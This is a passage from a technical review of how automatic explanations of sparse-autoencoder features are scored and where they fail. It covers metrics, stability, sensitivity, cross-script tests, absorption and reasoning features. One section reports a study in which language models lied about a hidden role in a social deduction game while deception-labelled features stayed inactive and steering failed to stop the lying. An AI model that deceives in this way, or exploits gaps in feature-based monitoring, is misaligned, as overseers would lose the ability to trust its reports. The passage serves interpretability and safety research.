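| "pet" (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "animal" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Of the three metrics, only IoU scores the correct explanation, "pet", above all the others. Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, and precision gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" the same score.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 metrics for scoring explanations. For each neuron, they started with a matching concept and labelled the inputs that contain it. In the missing labels test, they removed the label from a random half of those inputs, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of labelled inputs by adding the label to random others, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A metric passed if, in both tests,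 its value fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons. They ran the tests on real vision and language models and on simulated neurons.

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision–recall curve |
| Often miss explanations that are too broad | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, Pearson correlation on top-and-random samples |
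| Often miss explanations that are too narrow | Precision, mean difference in activation, and two others |
| Do poorly in both tests | Accuracy, Spearman correlation |

Two remaining metrics gave inconclusive results. Most of the failures came from rare activation. For example, if a feature activates on 0.1% of texts and the explanation fits exactly those, balanced accuracy is 1. Adding random texts until the explanation fits twice as many leaves recall at 1 and lowers the share of other texts it excludes from 100% to 99.9%. Balanced accuracy falls only to 0.9995, although precision falls to 0.50 and F1 to 0.67.

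This affects most of the scores described above. EleutherAI reported detection scores as balanced accuracy. Surprisal and embedding scoring use the AUC, and simulation scoring usually uses correlation on top-and-random samples. Ordinary Pearson correlation detected the extra labels for 99.9% of the real neurons, but this fell to 60% with top-and-random sampling.

Changing the formula without changing the texts would not be enough. On a balanced sample of 100 activating and 100 random texts, the extra labels in the example would fall on an average of only 0.1 random texts, and F1 would stay at about 0.9995. F1 passes the tests because Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it on data with the natural base rate. For a feature that activates on one text in a thousand, a random sample would need about 50,000 texts to include 50 activating ones, which explains why researchers prefer balanced samples.

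A second experiment used neurons whose function was already known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. The researchers measured how consistently each metric scored correct explanations above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Pearson correlation did best, averaging 0.88. F1 and IoU scored 0.81, recall 0.67, and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Oikarinen and colleagues present their two tests as a minimum requirement, so passing them does not prove that a metric is good.

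### Scoring a feature without an explanation

A low detection score can mean that the explanation is bad or that the feature has no recognisable pattern to explain. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, separate these two cases by testing the feature without an explanation. Their judge sees five short texts. Four activate the feature and come from the same activation decile, and the fifth is an intruder that activates other features but not this one. Double angle brackets mark the activating tokens in the four texts and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder. The judge has to pick out the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

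The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They were more than 80% accurate on a third of the features and less than 30% accurate on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the same features correlated with theirs at 0.84. It mostly did slightly worse, so it was probably not relying on patterns too obscure for people to notice. A much smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 27%.

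Comparing the two kinds of score helps show whether the problem lies in the feature or its explanation. If a feature scores well on the intruder task but its explanation scores badly on detection, there is a pattern that the explanation probably misses, so the explanation is worth rewriting. If both scores are bad, a new explanation of the feature's inputs is unlikely to help. The feature may still have a clear effect on the output, as the "reputation" feature does, but neither test would reveal that effect.

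The separation isn't perfect, because the random markings in the intruder may let the judge pick it out without understanding what the other four texts have in common. The results for Claude also correlated more strongly with fuzzing scores (0.74) than with detection scores (0.59), which suggests that the task depends more on the marked tokens than on the surrounding text.

Paulo and Belrose also used the task to test whether a feature's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. In this version, all five texts activated the feature, but one came from a different decile of activation strength. When four texts came from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, a Llama 70B judge found the odd one 51% of the time. If each feature responded to a single concept, texts from different deciles should have looked alike, and the judge should have stayed near 20%, the rate expected from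 guessing. This fits EleutherAI's observation that weak activations tend to be less related to a feature's main meaning.

A faster alternative checks whether a feature's activating texts have similar embeddings, using a model with 22 million parameters. Its scores had a correlation of just 0.48 with human accuracy on the intruder task, probably because the small model represented each passage as a whole and could not focus on the marked tokens.

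### How stable the scores are

Even a well-designed score is of little use for comparing features if repeating the test changes their ranking. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured the fraction of the variation in scores that came from consistent differences between features, and they call a fraction below 0.50 poor.

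| What changed | Detection (Pythia, Apertus) | Fuzzing (Pythia, Apertus) | Simulation (Pythia, Apertus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The random draw of activating examples | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.02, −0.05 |
| The explainer | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.57, 0.44 |
| The wording of the explanation | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.86, 0.93 |

Detection scores hardly depended on how the explanation was worded, but drawing new examples from the same corpus changed the scores of individual features almost completely. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Averages over all the features did not show this instability. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four corpora.

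Part of the instability may come from the small corpora. Each had 320,000 tokens (10,000 sequences of 32), compared with the 10 million that Paulo and colleagues used, so rare features would have had few activating examples. Scores based on more text may well be steadier, but until someone shows that they are, a difference of 0.05 between the detection scores of two "plant" features is a poor reason to choose one over the other. Scoring both again on several new samples of text would show whether the difference persists.

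## Features that stay silent where their explanation applies

Balanced detection tests reveal little about an explanation's precision, so some researchers have written or translated texts that should activate a feature and checked whether they do. They found features that look clear from their top-activating examples but stay inactive on very similar passages. Someone who relied on such a feature to flag text about plants would miss some of it and could not tell this from the explanation.

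### Feature sensitivity

Tian and colleagues tested features without using their explanations, so that a poor explanation could not affect the result. They measured feature sensitivity, which is how often a feature activates on new texts similar to those that activate it, in four steps:

1. They ran 2 million tokens of text through the model and collected 15 passages for each feature. Ten had the highest activations, and five came from a random sample that favoured stronger activations.
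2. They shortened each passage to ten tokens on either side of an activating token.
3. GPT-4.1 mini read the 15 passages, with the activating tokens marked, and wrote ten new ones that kept what the originals had in common.
4. They ran the new passages through the model. The feature's sensitivity is the share that activated it.

In early trials, GPT-4.1 mini also received an automatic explanation of the feature. The new passages then activated the feature less often, apparently because some explanations were too general.

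The main test used an SAE with about a million features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061, dropping those that activated too rarely to supply 15 passages or stayed inactive on more than 10% of their own shortened passages. Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

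Ten passages per feature give only a rough measurement. A feature that activates on 70% of such texts in the long run has a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or less, so some of the 82 probably activate more often than their scores indicate. Luck is less likely to explain the 23. Eight of the interpretable features activated on none of their new passages. For three of the eight, the test may be at fault, because the passages opened with the words meant to activate the feature, and features generally failed more often when little text came before those words.

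The generated texts might also have failed to activate the feature because GPT-4.1 mini wrote poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's activating passages without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the real passages and one as unrelated. They rated 83% of genuine activating passages as indistinguishable.

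Interpretability scores predict sensitivity only weakly, with a correlation of 0.24. Sensitivity falls more consistently as SAEs get wider. In Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 with about a million. Tian and colleagues still found the decline after adjusting for how often features activate, and they also found it in smaller SAEs of seven designs. A wider SAE may offer a closer match for a narrow query, but the matched feature is more likely to miss relevant text.

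These averages leave out many features. The filters removed 51% of the features sampled from the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% of those from the widest. Some of the removed features may need more than ten tokens of context, so the study can't determine how reliable they are.

### The same sentence in another language or script

GPT-4.1 mini's passages stayed close to the originals. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested features on translations. Serbian is useful for this because it can be written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so a sentence can change script while its language, wording and meaning stay the same.

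Karne took 300 sentences from a translation benchmark, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected. Karne then ran all the versions through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each sentence.

The test included a feature for a given sentence only if it activated on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. These differ in language, script and wording, so a feature that activates on both probably responds to some part of the sentence's meaning. A Claude model also had to classify the feature's Neuronpedia explanation as describing content rather than spelling, formatting or a particular language. At layer 53, 1,392 feature-sentence pairs met both criteria, covering 555 features. The table shows how often the feature was inactive on other versions of the sentence.

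| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Feature 7069 at layer 40 has the explanation "musical instruments". It activated on a sentence about which way to move a bow when the sentence was in English, Russian or Latin-script Serbian, but not when it was in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

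The layer 53 features were inactive on about 95% of unrelated sentences, so even the highest miss rate in the table is far below chance. But the gap between the two scripts grew from almost nothing at layer 16 to a ratio of 1.35 at layer 53 (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The smaller Gemma-3-1B did much worse on Serbian. At the last layer tested, its features missed 5.9% of English paraphrases, 49.4% of Latin-script sentences and 58.2% of Cyrillic ones.

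Karne calls the cross-language differences upper bounds because the selection used English and Russian sentences but no Serbian ones. Suppose a feature activates on half of all sentences about airports in every language, depending on the details. Keeping only the sentences whose English original activates it favours details that activate the feature, and the English paraphrase shares most of those details. The Russian original benefits in the same way, because the Russian paraphrase also had to activate the feature. Serbian would therefore look somewhat worse even if the feature treated all the languages equally. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem.

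The model that classified the explanations did not see the sentences, so some explanations may not have fitted them. Karne checked 60 misses by hand, 15 from each layer. In 92% of them, the explanation at least partly described the feature's top-activating examples. But the concept it named was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences, and fully present in 42%. In one of the study's printed examples, the explanation is "emergency preparedness" and the sentence is about negotiators and prisoners' demands.

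So in roughly four out of ten misses, the explanation did not apply to the sentence, and the feature's inactivity was not a precision error. The explanation instead failed to cover the feature's activation on the English and Russian versions. Multiplying 34.6% by 0.58 would not give a corrected miss rate, because the sentences on which the features did activate would need the same check. Karne was the only annotator and could see which script each feature had missed.

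The study provides stronger evidence about the features than about their explanations. The ratio between the scripts at layer 53 was almost the same (1.36) when Gemini wrote the explanations, and the Cyrillic disadvantage remained when Karne skipped the content filter. But a feature that activates in the middle of a Serbian sentence and not on its last token counts as a miss, so the rates may overstate how often a feature is inactive throughout a sentence.

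Karne suggests that the features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most in training. English makes up 40 to 45% of the pages in recent snapshots of Common Crawl, a large web archive, Russian 6 to 7%, and Serbian, which people write more often in Latin script online, less than 0.3%. The miss rates rise in that order, but three languages are too few to establish the cause. Karne also notes that a related feature might activate when one misses.

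### When a more specific feature takes over

Chanin and colleagues had already shown one way for this to happen, which they call feature absorption. It follows from the penalty that SAE training puts on each active feature. Suppose the model represents the word "short" as the sum of two directions, one for starting with S and one for the word itself:

x = d_S + d_short

An SAE could reconstruct x with two features, one for each direction, at a penalty of 2λ. Or its "short" feature could learn the combined direction d_S + d_short, which reconstructs x equally well with the "starts with S" feature inactive, at a penalty of only λ. Because "short" always starts with S, the second option lowers the penalty by λ every time the word appears. The "starts with S" feature still activates on "sun", so a reader of its top-activating examples would see nothing wrong.

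Chanin and colleagues tested this reasoning on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then changed the data so that one feature, present in 5% of cases, occurred only together with another that was present in 25%. The SAE's detector for the more common feature stopped activating whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases it should have detected. Its decoder direction was still correct.

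The same thing happened in Gemma-2-2b with feature 6510 at layer 3, the "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which activates on variants of "short", activates instead. The "starts with S" component of its decoder direction is only about a fifth as large as feature 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly. Switching off feature 1085 harmed the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085's direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

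"A is for Absorption" measures how common absorption is by finding words whose first letter a probe can read from the model's activations while all of the SAE's main features for that letter are inactive. It counts a case as absorption if one other feature, with at least a small component in the letter's direction, clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer. Every language-model SAE tested showed absorption, and wider and sparser ones showed more. The count is probably too low because it excludes cases where several features together replace the main feature or where the main feature activates weakly. The measurement also stops at layer 17 of Gemma-2-2b, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later token.

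If the mechanism also applies to topics, a feature explained as "references to plants" could stay inactive on "oak" because the SAE has a separate oak feature. The explanation would then be right about the feature's general subject but have low precision. A search for "plant" might still find the oak feature, but only if that feature's explanation is close enough to the search term.

But most of the direct evidence is about spelling. *Tree SAE* (2026), which presents an SAE designed to learn hierarchies of features, still measures absorption with the first-letter task. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the task to families of concepts and also measures partial absorption, in which the main features activate but supply less of the concept's direction than the model's activations contain.

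Absorption does not account for every miss. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that first-letter features also missed some tokens that no other feature had absorbed, and that the model encoded the first letter of these tokens weakly. The detected and missed tokens were split by language, similar to Karne's result. Looking for a more specific feature would not help in such cases, because there may be little for any feature to detect.

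### Features near the cutoff

Rewording a text can also deactivate a feature in a TopK SAE, which allows at most k active features. The SAE scores every feature, keeps the k highest scores, and sets the rest to zero, along with any of the k that are not positive. A feature can therefore be set to zero because another feature now scores higher. The invented example below uses k = 3.

| Feature | Score on the original | Score on the paraphrase |
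|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| B | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| "plants" | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The "plants" feature is active on the original and inactive on the paraphrase, although its score barely changed. With a fixed threshold of 1.5, it would have been active on both.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in GPT-2 small. The researchers trained TopK SAEs of three widths, each with three values of k, and tested them on 148 pairs of a text and its paraphrase. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. In SAEs with 3,072 features and k = 32, rare features that were active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase 65.0% of the time. With 12,288 features and k = 128, the figure was 58.5%. Common features stayed active more than 95% of the time in both configurations.

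Comparing all nine combinations of width and k showed that k was responsible. The sensitivity of rare features, averaged over the three widths, fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. Averaged over k, it stayed between 0.570 and 0.589 at every width. A larger k made the reconstruction more accurate but also packed the scores more closely around the cutoff.

In the widest SAE with k = 128, Huang and colleagues sorted the selected features into eight equal groups by how far their scores were above the cutoff. Paraphrasing removed 94.1% of the features in the group closest to the cutoff and 0.6% in the group farthest from it. The 94.1% may make the problem look worse than it is, because the groups seem to include selected features that had non-positive scores and were never active. The group sizes add up to almost exactly 128 features for each of 295 pairs.

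Two design choices limit how far the results apply to a concept search. The researchers averaged each text's activations over its tokens before giving them to the SAE, although they had trained it on single tokens and people normally use it that way. They also called a feature rare if it was active on 0.5 to 5% of activation vectors. About three quarters of the working features in the widest SAE were rarer than that, so the averaged results exclude them.

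The result also seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity rose slightly when more features were active at once. But Tian's group averaged over all the features that passed their filters and used new texts on the same theme, whereas Huang and colleagues tested rare features with paraphrases. No study has run both tests on the same SAEs.

To fix this, Huang and colleagues added a training term that penalises the SAE when a feature active on the original text does not score clearly higher on the paraphrase than the features just below the cutoff. On 1,712 new pairs, the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The term raised sensitivity by 1.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was already 0.929, and made no clear difference in Gemma 2 9B.

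The Gemma Scope SAEs behind most of the search tools use a separate threshold for each feature, so one feature cannot keep another from activating by being stronger. A feature can still fall just below its threshold when the wording changes. In Karne's data for layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their threshold, while the median feature was at 1.67 times its threshold. Small shifts in activation could therefore explain some of the misses there, but probably not most of them.

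Huang and colleagues warn that some features respond to particular words or sentence structures that a paraphrase is supposed to change. If the explanation is "the word 'stop'" and the paraphrase uses "halt", the feature should be inactive. An inactive feature lowers precision only if the explanation still fits the paraphrase.

### Features explained as deception

Explanations are hardest to verify when people use features to monitor a model's behaviour. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) adapts a social deduction game in which players have hidden roles. The model reads a made-up transcript of earlier rounds in which it plays the Fascist Leader. The other players then demand to know which side it is on. A rule forbids lying, but nobody enforces it, and the model will probably lose if it tells the truth. All 38 models tested lied at least once, though the number of trials per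 model ranged from 2 to 30.

The researchers then examined Gemma Scope features whose explanations mention deception. Those labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most examples where the model lied. Only feature 5665, labelled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably. The main text reports this result without activation rates or a comparison with honest answers.

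DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by adjusting more than 100 features related to deception. The model kept lying even with these features at their lowest setting, although adjusting a feature for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas. They conclude that automatic explanations fail to capture strategic dishonesty, and describe their findings as preliminary.

The conclusion follows only if a feature with the explanation "deception and betrayal" should activate when the model itself deceives someone. But an explainer writes the explanation from passages of text, so the explanation most naturally describes text about deception, such as a novel about an unfaithful husband. When a model with the role of Fascist Leader says it is a Liberal, the sentence itself is ordinary and is a lie only because of the role assigned earlier. A feature could activate on every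 passage about betrayal and stay inactive here, and its explanation would still be accurate as long as "deception" isn't read as "the model is deceiving".

Two of the explanations clearly don't fit the game, which involves neither news nor real political speech. "Deception and manipulation" is less clear, because the transcript includes a rule against lying and players who suspect one another. We might expect a feature for text about deception to activate on those parts. If it didn't, that would be evidence against the explanation or the feature's sensitivity. The conclusion depends on which tokens the researchers examined, but they report only whole examples.

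Comparing different kinds of text would help determine whether an explanation is wrong or has been misread. The table shows what each kind of feature should do.

| Text | Feature for text about deception | Feature for the model's own deceiving |
|---|---|---|
| The model accurately summarises a fraud trial | Active | Inactive |
| The model lies about its role without mentioning deception | Inactive | Active |
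| The model states its role truthfully without mentioning deception | Inactive | Inactive |

If a feature's explanation mentions deception but the feature is inactive in all three cases, either the explanation is wrong or the feature has low sensitivity. The game covers only the second of the three cases, so it leaves open whether the explanations are wrong. It is still good evidence that an auditor cannot conclude that a model is honest just because features found by searching for "deception" are inactive.

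## Features that respond to something their explanation does not say

An explanation can also have low recall, meaning that the feature activates on text the explanation doesn't cover. A search for one of the missing concepts will not find the feature, and anyone who uses the feature to detect the concept in its explanation will also get hits on unrelated text. Sometimes the explanation names the wrong property altogether, because that property happened to appear alongside the real one in the examples.

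### Patterns that only the top examples share

Explainers work on the assumption that a feature responds to whatever its top-activating examples have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can fail in BERT, an older language model from Google. They ran 624,712 sentences from four text collections through the model and read the ten sentences from each collection that most strongly activated a given neuron. The top sentences for neuron 221 had a clear theme in three of the collections, but the theme was different in each.

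| Collection | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | Begin with a date |
| Novels | Describe someone taking out an object, such as a business card |

A researcher with only one of these collections would have confidently written a wrong explanation. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

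They also tested random directions in the model's activation space. Two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random samples. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random samples. A shared theme was therefore no evidence that a neuron represented a particular concept. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction picks out a different group of similar sentences in each collection.

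The effect may be weaker for SAE features, which are zero on most text, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues used a single dense vector for each sentence. But explainers work from one corpus and mostly from the strongest activations, and weaker activations often look different. Paulo and Belrose found that a judge could pick out a weakly activating passage from among four strongly activating ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne report the same impression of Gemma-2-2b features in a post on the forum LessWrong. The top activations often looked clean, while the lower ones, which make up over 98% of the total, were much noisier. They don't count how many features had this problem, and some of the weak activations may be noise rather than a second meaning.

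### The best-scored explanations of 2023

Huang and colleagues measured the precision and recall, as defined earlier, of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They sampled 300 explanations with a simulation score of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of the neurons reached. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one in a sentence. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. In a manual check, more than 95% of the test sentences were valid.

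Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so on average half of the strings that activated a neuron fell outside its explanation. The neuron explained as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. The explanations still did far better than explanations paired with random neurons, with an average F1 score of 0.56 compared with zero. Within the sample, a higher simulation score did not predict a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1), though the simulation scores ranged only from 0.8 to 1, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

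Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons influence the output as their explanations suggest. For example, while the model completes "The year after 2023 is", they replace a neuron's activation with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer this way, so they also changed groups of neurons, for concepts such as numbers, verbs and places.

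Groups of neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as random groups on most tasks and better only for numbers. Groups chosen because their activations tracked the concept did much better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. So the layer contained neurons that mattered for the task, but the explanations did not reliably identify them.

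It is hard to tell whether later explainers do better, because the published tests differ. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 explain randomly chosen SAE features in one pass, as Neuronpedia does, and measured how reliably new text written from each explanation activated the feature. The average for Gemma-2-2b was 0.42, below the precision of 0.64 that Huang and colleagues found, but Huang and colleagues tested only neurons from the best-scored fraction of a percent. Andrylie and colleagues report an average recall of 0.64 for language-specific features, above the 0.50 that Huang and colleagues found, but their figure comes from a different kind of test that relies on a judge's predictions. A fair comparison would run Huang and colleagues' 2023 tests on a current explainer's SAE explanations, without selecting only the best-scored ones.

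### Features with several meanings

A short phrase will have low recall if the feature responds to two unrelated things. The structured explanations of Ma and colleagues address this with separate components. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, instead write several explanations per feature. Their method, PRISM, has four steps:

1. Run a large web corpus through the model and take 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1% of the feature's activations.
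2. Turn each excerpt into a vector with a text-embedding model.
3. Sort the vectors into five clusters with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of five centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
4. Give Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 strongest excerpts from each cluster, with the activating tokens in brackets, and have it describe what they share.

PRISM's explanations for neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles, although OpenAI had described the neuron as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM produces five explanations for every feature, and those for a feature with one meaning resemble one another. Kopf and colleagues therefore use the average embedding similarity between the five to estimate how varied a feature's meanings are.

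An explanation's score measures how well the feature's activation separates texts generated to fit the explanation from control texts. The score is an AUC, so 0.5 is chance. In the table, the single explanations for GPT-2 XL come from GPT-4, and those for the other models come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

| Features | Best of PRISM's five | Average of the five | Single explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
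| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of five explanations tends to score higher than a single one even if none is informative. When Kopf and colleagues assigned GPT-2 XL explanations to the wrong neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, while the average was 0.52. PRISM's 0.85 is well above 0.65, so at least one of its explanations usually fits a GPT-2 XL neuron. But someone reading all five doesn't know which one fits, and PRISM's explanations were on average about as good as GPT-4's.

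PRISM did not improve the scores for SAE features, possibly because these features had fewer distinct meanings to separate. The five explanations of each Gemma Scope feature were the most alike of any in the study. The scoring could also be too harsh on SAE features. Kopf and colleagues' AUC counts a pair of texts as a success only if one activation is strictly higher than the other, and an SAE feature's activation is often exactly zero on both. These ties might explain why the average was below chance.

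Giving each feature five explanations would let a user searching for a concept find a feature under any of its meanings, such as either sense of "plant". It would also increase the number of explanations in Li and colleagues' tool from 425,984 to about 2.1 million. If PRISM's scores on SAE features are right, many of the added explanations would match their features poorly, and the search would return more wrong results.

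### Reasoning features that respond to the accompanying words

A feature can seem to detect a concept when it detects something else that nearly always appears alongside it. Several studies have looked for features behind a model's step-by-step reasoning by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text. Worked solutions contain many phrases such as "wait" and "let's", so a feature that detects only those phrases would pass the comparison. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for this in three stages.

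**Selection.** They compared each of two sets of reasoning texts, one from difficult mathematics problems and one from general questions, with ordinary web text. For each SAE and set, they kept the 100 features with the largest difference in activation, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation).

To test each candidate feature by token injection, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. If the feature tracks reasoning, a few inserted words should not activate it. They tried several ways of inserting them and classified the feature by the strongest effect.

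Gemini 3 Pro then tried to falsify the claim that the remaining features detect reasoning, testing up to 20 per SAE and set. It guessed what each feature detects and wrote two kinds of counterexample: texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but should not activate it. A text without reasoning counted if its activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

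The main experiments covered seven SAEs and two sets of reasoning texts, with 1,400 candidates in total. Injected words had a large effect on 614 of them (44%), a small or medium effect on 422 (30%) and a negligible effect on 364 (26%). The share with at least a small effect ranged from 45 to 90%, depending on the SAE and the texts. Ma, Liang and colleagues put 248 of the 364 candidates with a negligible effect through the falsification stage. Gemini classified none as a genuine reasoning feature and concluded with high confidence that 236 responded to something else. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or on the formal style of "We are given".

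The researchers suggest that the sparsity penalty favours such cues. In an example with invented numbers, reasoning text produces a fixed component of length 5 for a cue such as "wait", and a component of length 10 for the reasoning itself. The reasoning component varies from text to text and is spread over 100 directions, so its value along each is typically about 1. The analysis uses a penalty of λ times the size of the activations, which lowers every value by λ/2 and sets values below λ/2 to zero. With λ = 4, the cue's value falls from 5 to 3. About 95 of the other 100 values become zero, and the reasoning component loses about 99% of its squared length, although it began twice as long as the cue. A real SAE could learn directions for common kinds of reasoning, and the researchers present their analysis only as motivation for their tests.

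The injection results are good evidence that a difference in activation is not enough to call something a reasoning feature. The zero out of 248 result is harder to interpret. A feature could activate on nearly all reasoning and very little else and still fail, because Gemini has to find only a few exceptions. Gemini also based the final classification on counterexamples it had written itself. Testing features for an uncontroversial topic, such as plants, in the same way would show how hard the test is to pass. Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could spread its reasoning over many features, which a search for a single feature would miss.

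### Fifty explanations checked by hand

To find out where automatic explanations fail, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked explanations of the first 50 features in a layer 20 SAE for Gemma-2-2b. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the explanations using EleutherAI's Delphi software. Parkhamchuk and Payne required each explanation to cover most of the feature's activations, be brief, withstand attempts to find exceptions, have clear limits and mention any clear effect the feature had on the model's output.

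Nineteen of the 50 explanations (38%) failed at least one requirement. Seven were too broad or too narrow, which the researchers call poor sensitivity. Another seven described the input when the feature was better described by its effect on the output. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One factual error was the explanation "short substrings" for a feature that activates on tokens ending in "u". Another explanation attributed a feature's activations to the preposition "on", when the feature responds to nouns related to television. One of the unclear explanations used 89 words to list weekdays and times when 14 would have been enough.

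For someone searching by concept, the relevant failure rate is lower than 38%. The three unclear explanations may be accurate, and the seven that missed an effect on the output may still be right about the input. The other nine (18%) misdescribe what activates the feature. The 38% is also uncertain because it comes from only 50 features. Even if they were a random sample of the SAE, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. Two people made the judgements by their own criteria. The features also come from layer 20, late in the model, where Arad and colleagues found many features with strong effects on the output.

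The number of features whose output differs in meaning from their input depends on the standard used. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 215 Gemma-2-2b features for which they had good explanations of both input and output. For 70.7% of these features, the two differed in meaning but were usually related. One feature, for example, activates on tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. Parkhamchuk and Payne would not necessarily reject "tourism" as an explanation of that feature, because they counted only features that the output describes better.

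### Explainers that test their own explanations

An explainer could catch many of these errors by testing its explanation. An explainer agent does this in a loop. It writes an explanation, composes some texts that should activate the feature and some that should not, runs them through the model, and revises the explanation to fit the results. Four projects have compared explanations from such agents with explanations written in one pass, and their results differ on how much the loop helps.

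Han and colleagues built an agent, SAGE, that starts with four candidate explanations, tests each one, and then accepts, rejects or refines it. They compared its explanations with the one-pass explanations on ten features from each of four layers in three models. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same top examples. The table gives averages over the four layers. The generative score measures how reliably text written from an explanation activates the feature, and the predictive score measures how well the explanation predicts activations on existing text.

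| Model | Generative, one pass | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one pass | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

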